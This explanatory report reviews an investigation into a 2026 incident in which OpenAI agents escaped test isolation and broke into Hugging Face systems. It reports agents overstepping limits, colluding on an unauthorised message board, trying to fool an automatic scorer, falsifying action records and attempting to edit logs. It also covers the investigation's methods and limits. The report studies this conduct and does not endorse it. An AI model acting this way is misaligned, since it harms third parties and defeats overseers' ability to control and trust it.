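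The regulator would also have to separate incidents in which the software decided to drive on from those in which a remote assistant gave the wrong answer. If most of the later incidents followed an assistant's wrong answer, the update could have fixed the original fault without preventing them.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI's models got around controls meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity tests and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August and that an outside team published a 91-page analysis the same day.

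For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices trying to establish what the agents did, why they did it and how they worked together. Wijk and Cotra are from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

The investigators relied mainly on a copy of an unauthorised message board, where agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and on about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote as it worked. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

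The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated the action times and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI had retrieved for 20 actions. They also traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them. These links can establish the order of events even when the times are uncertain.

### Counting the participants

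Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in, though some may have done so only briefly.

OpenAI chose the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search would tend to miss any agent that saw the board and declined to join, so the investigators could not have used the set to estimate the share of agents that took part. OpenAI later searched for agents that had interacted with the board, whether or not they joined the attack, and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set.

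From the larger set, the investigators also learned that a word that kept appearing in messages was part of an agent's name. They had taken it for a phase of a project.

To check whether their set of agents was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board. The transcripts covered a little over 90 per cent of it because many had gaps. Some agents had also communicated elsewhere, though probably not much.

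OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, but neither set included any that never found the board. The 90 per cent figure therefore describes only what agents did once established on the board, not how likely an agent was to get there or how a similar agent would behave alone.

### Inferring a motive

In July, Fortune (2026) had reported that the agents were looking for answers that would let them pass a test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' main motive was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

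Their conclusion rests partly on the agents' messages and written reasoning, but the circumstances also support it, even if the agents described their own motives inaccurately. Many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible to solve as intended. The group had also found a way to produce the expected answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how each agent had obtained its answer. Stolen answers would therefore have been of little use, while information about the scorer might have helped.

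The evidence for why individual agents joined is weaker. In their reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but expressed a wish to help their "peers". An OpenAI researcher suggested that training had taught the models to collaborate with other agents in some situations. The investigators did not examine the training, and both explanations could be true.

Investigators could have tested these explanations with a replay, for example by giving an agent the same history without its peers' messages and seeing whether it still joined. But about 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. Wijk and colleagues could not run it, so they could not test either explanation.

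### Records within the agents' reach

The agents had falsified records of an action in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent. They were trying to deceive the scorer, not human investigators, and every false record that Wijk and colleagues found was a small, obvious test. The researchers looked for subtler changes and found none, but a successful one might have left no trace in the transcript.

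The message board had a similar weakness. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator permissions on the system that stored it. In the transcripts, the investigators found attempts to edit or delete messages, but none that succeeded. They thought it unlikely that agents had materially changed the copy, but could not rule it out. Hashes anchored outside that system would have let them check whether messages recorded before the agents gained that access had been altered.

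Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack had run the same model. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, which could make its conduct seem more reasonable. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception but were not confident that they would have detected it. The counts they could trace to individual messages are therefore more reliable than their general impressions of how the attacking agents thought.

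OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some editing and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings.

### What lay outside the review

The outside review concentrated on 7 to 13 July, but OpenAI traced the behaviour back more than two months before the incident, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. Outsiders depend on OpenAI's own investigation for the period before 7 July.

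According to OpenAI's technical report, safeguards in the company's public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues thought one kind of safeguard, which OpenAI had switched off for the tests, would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. They did not test this, and checking the claims in OpenAI's report was outside their agreed scope.
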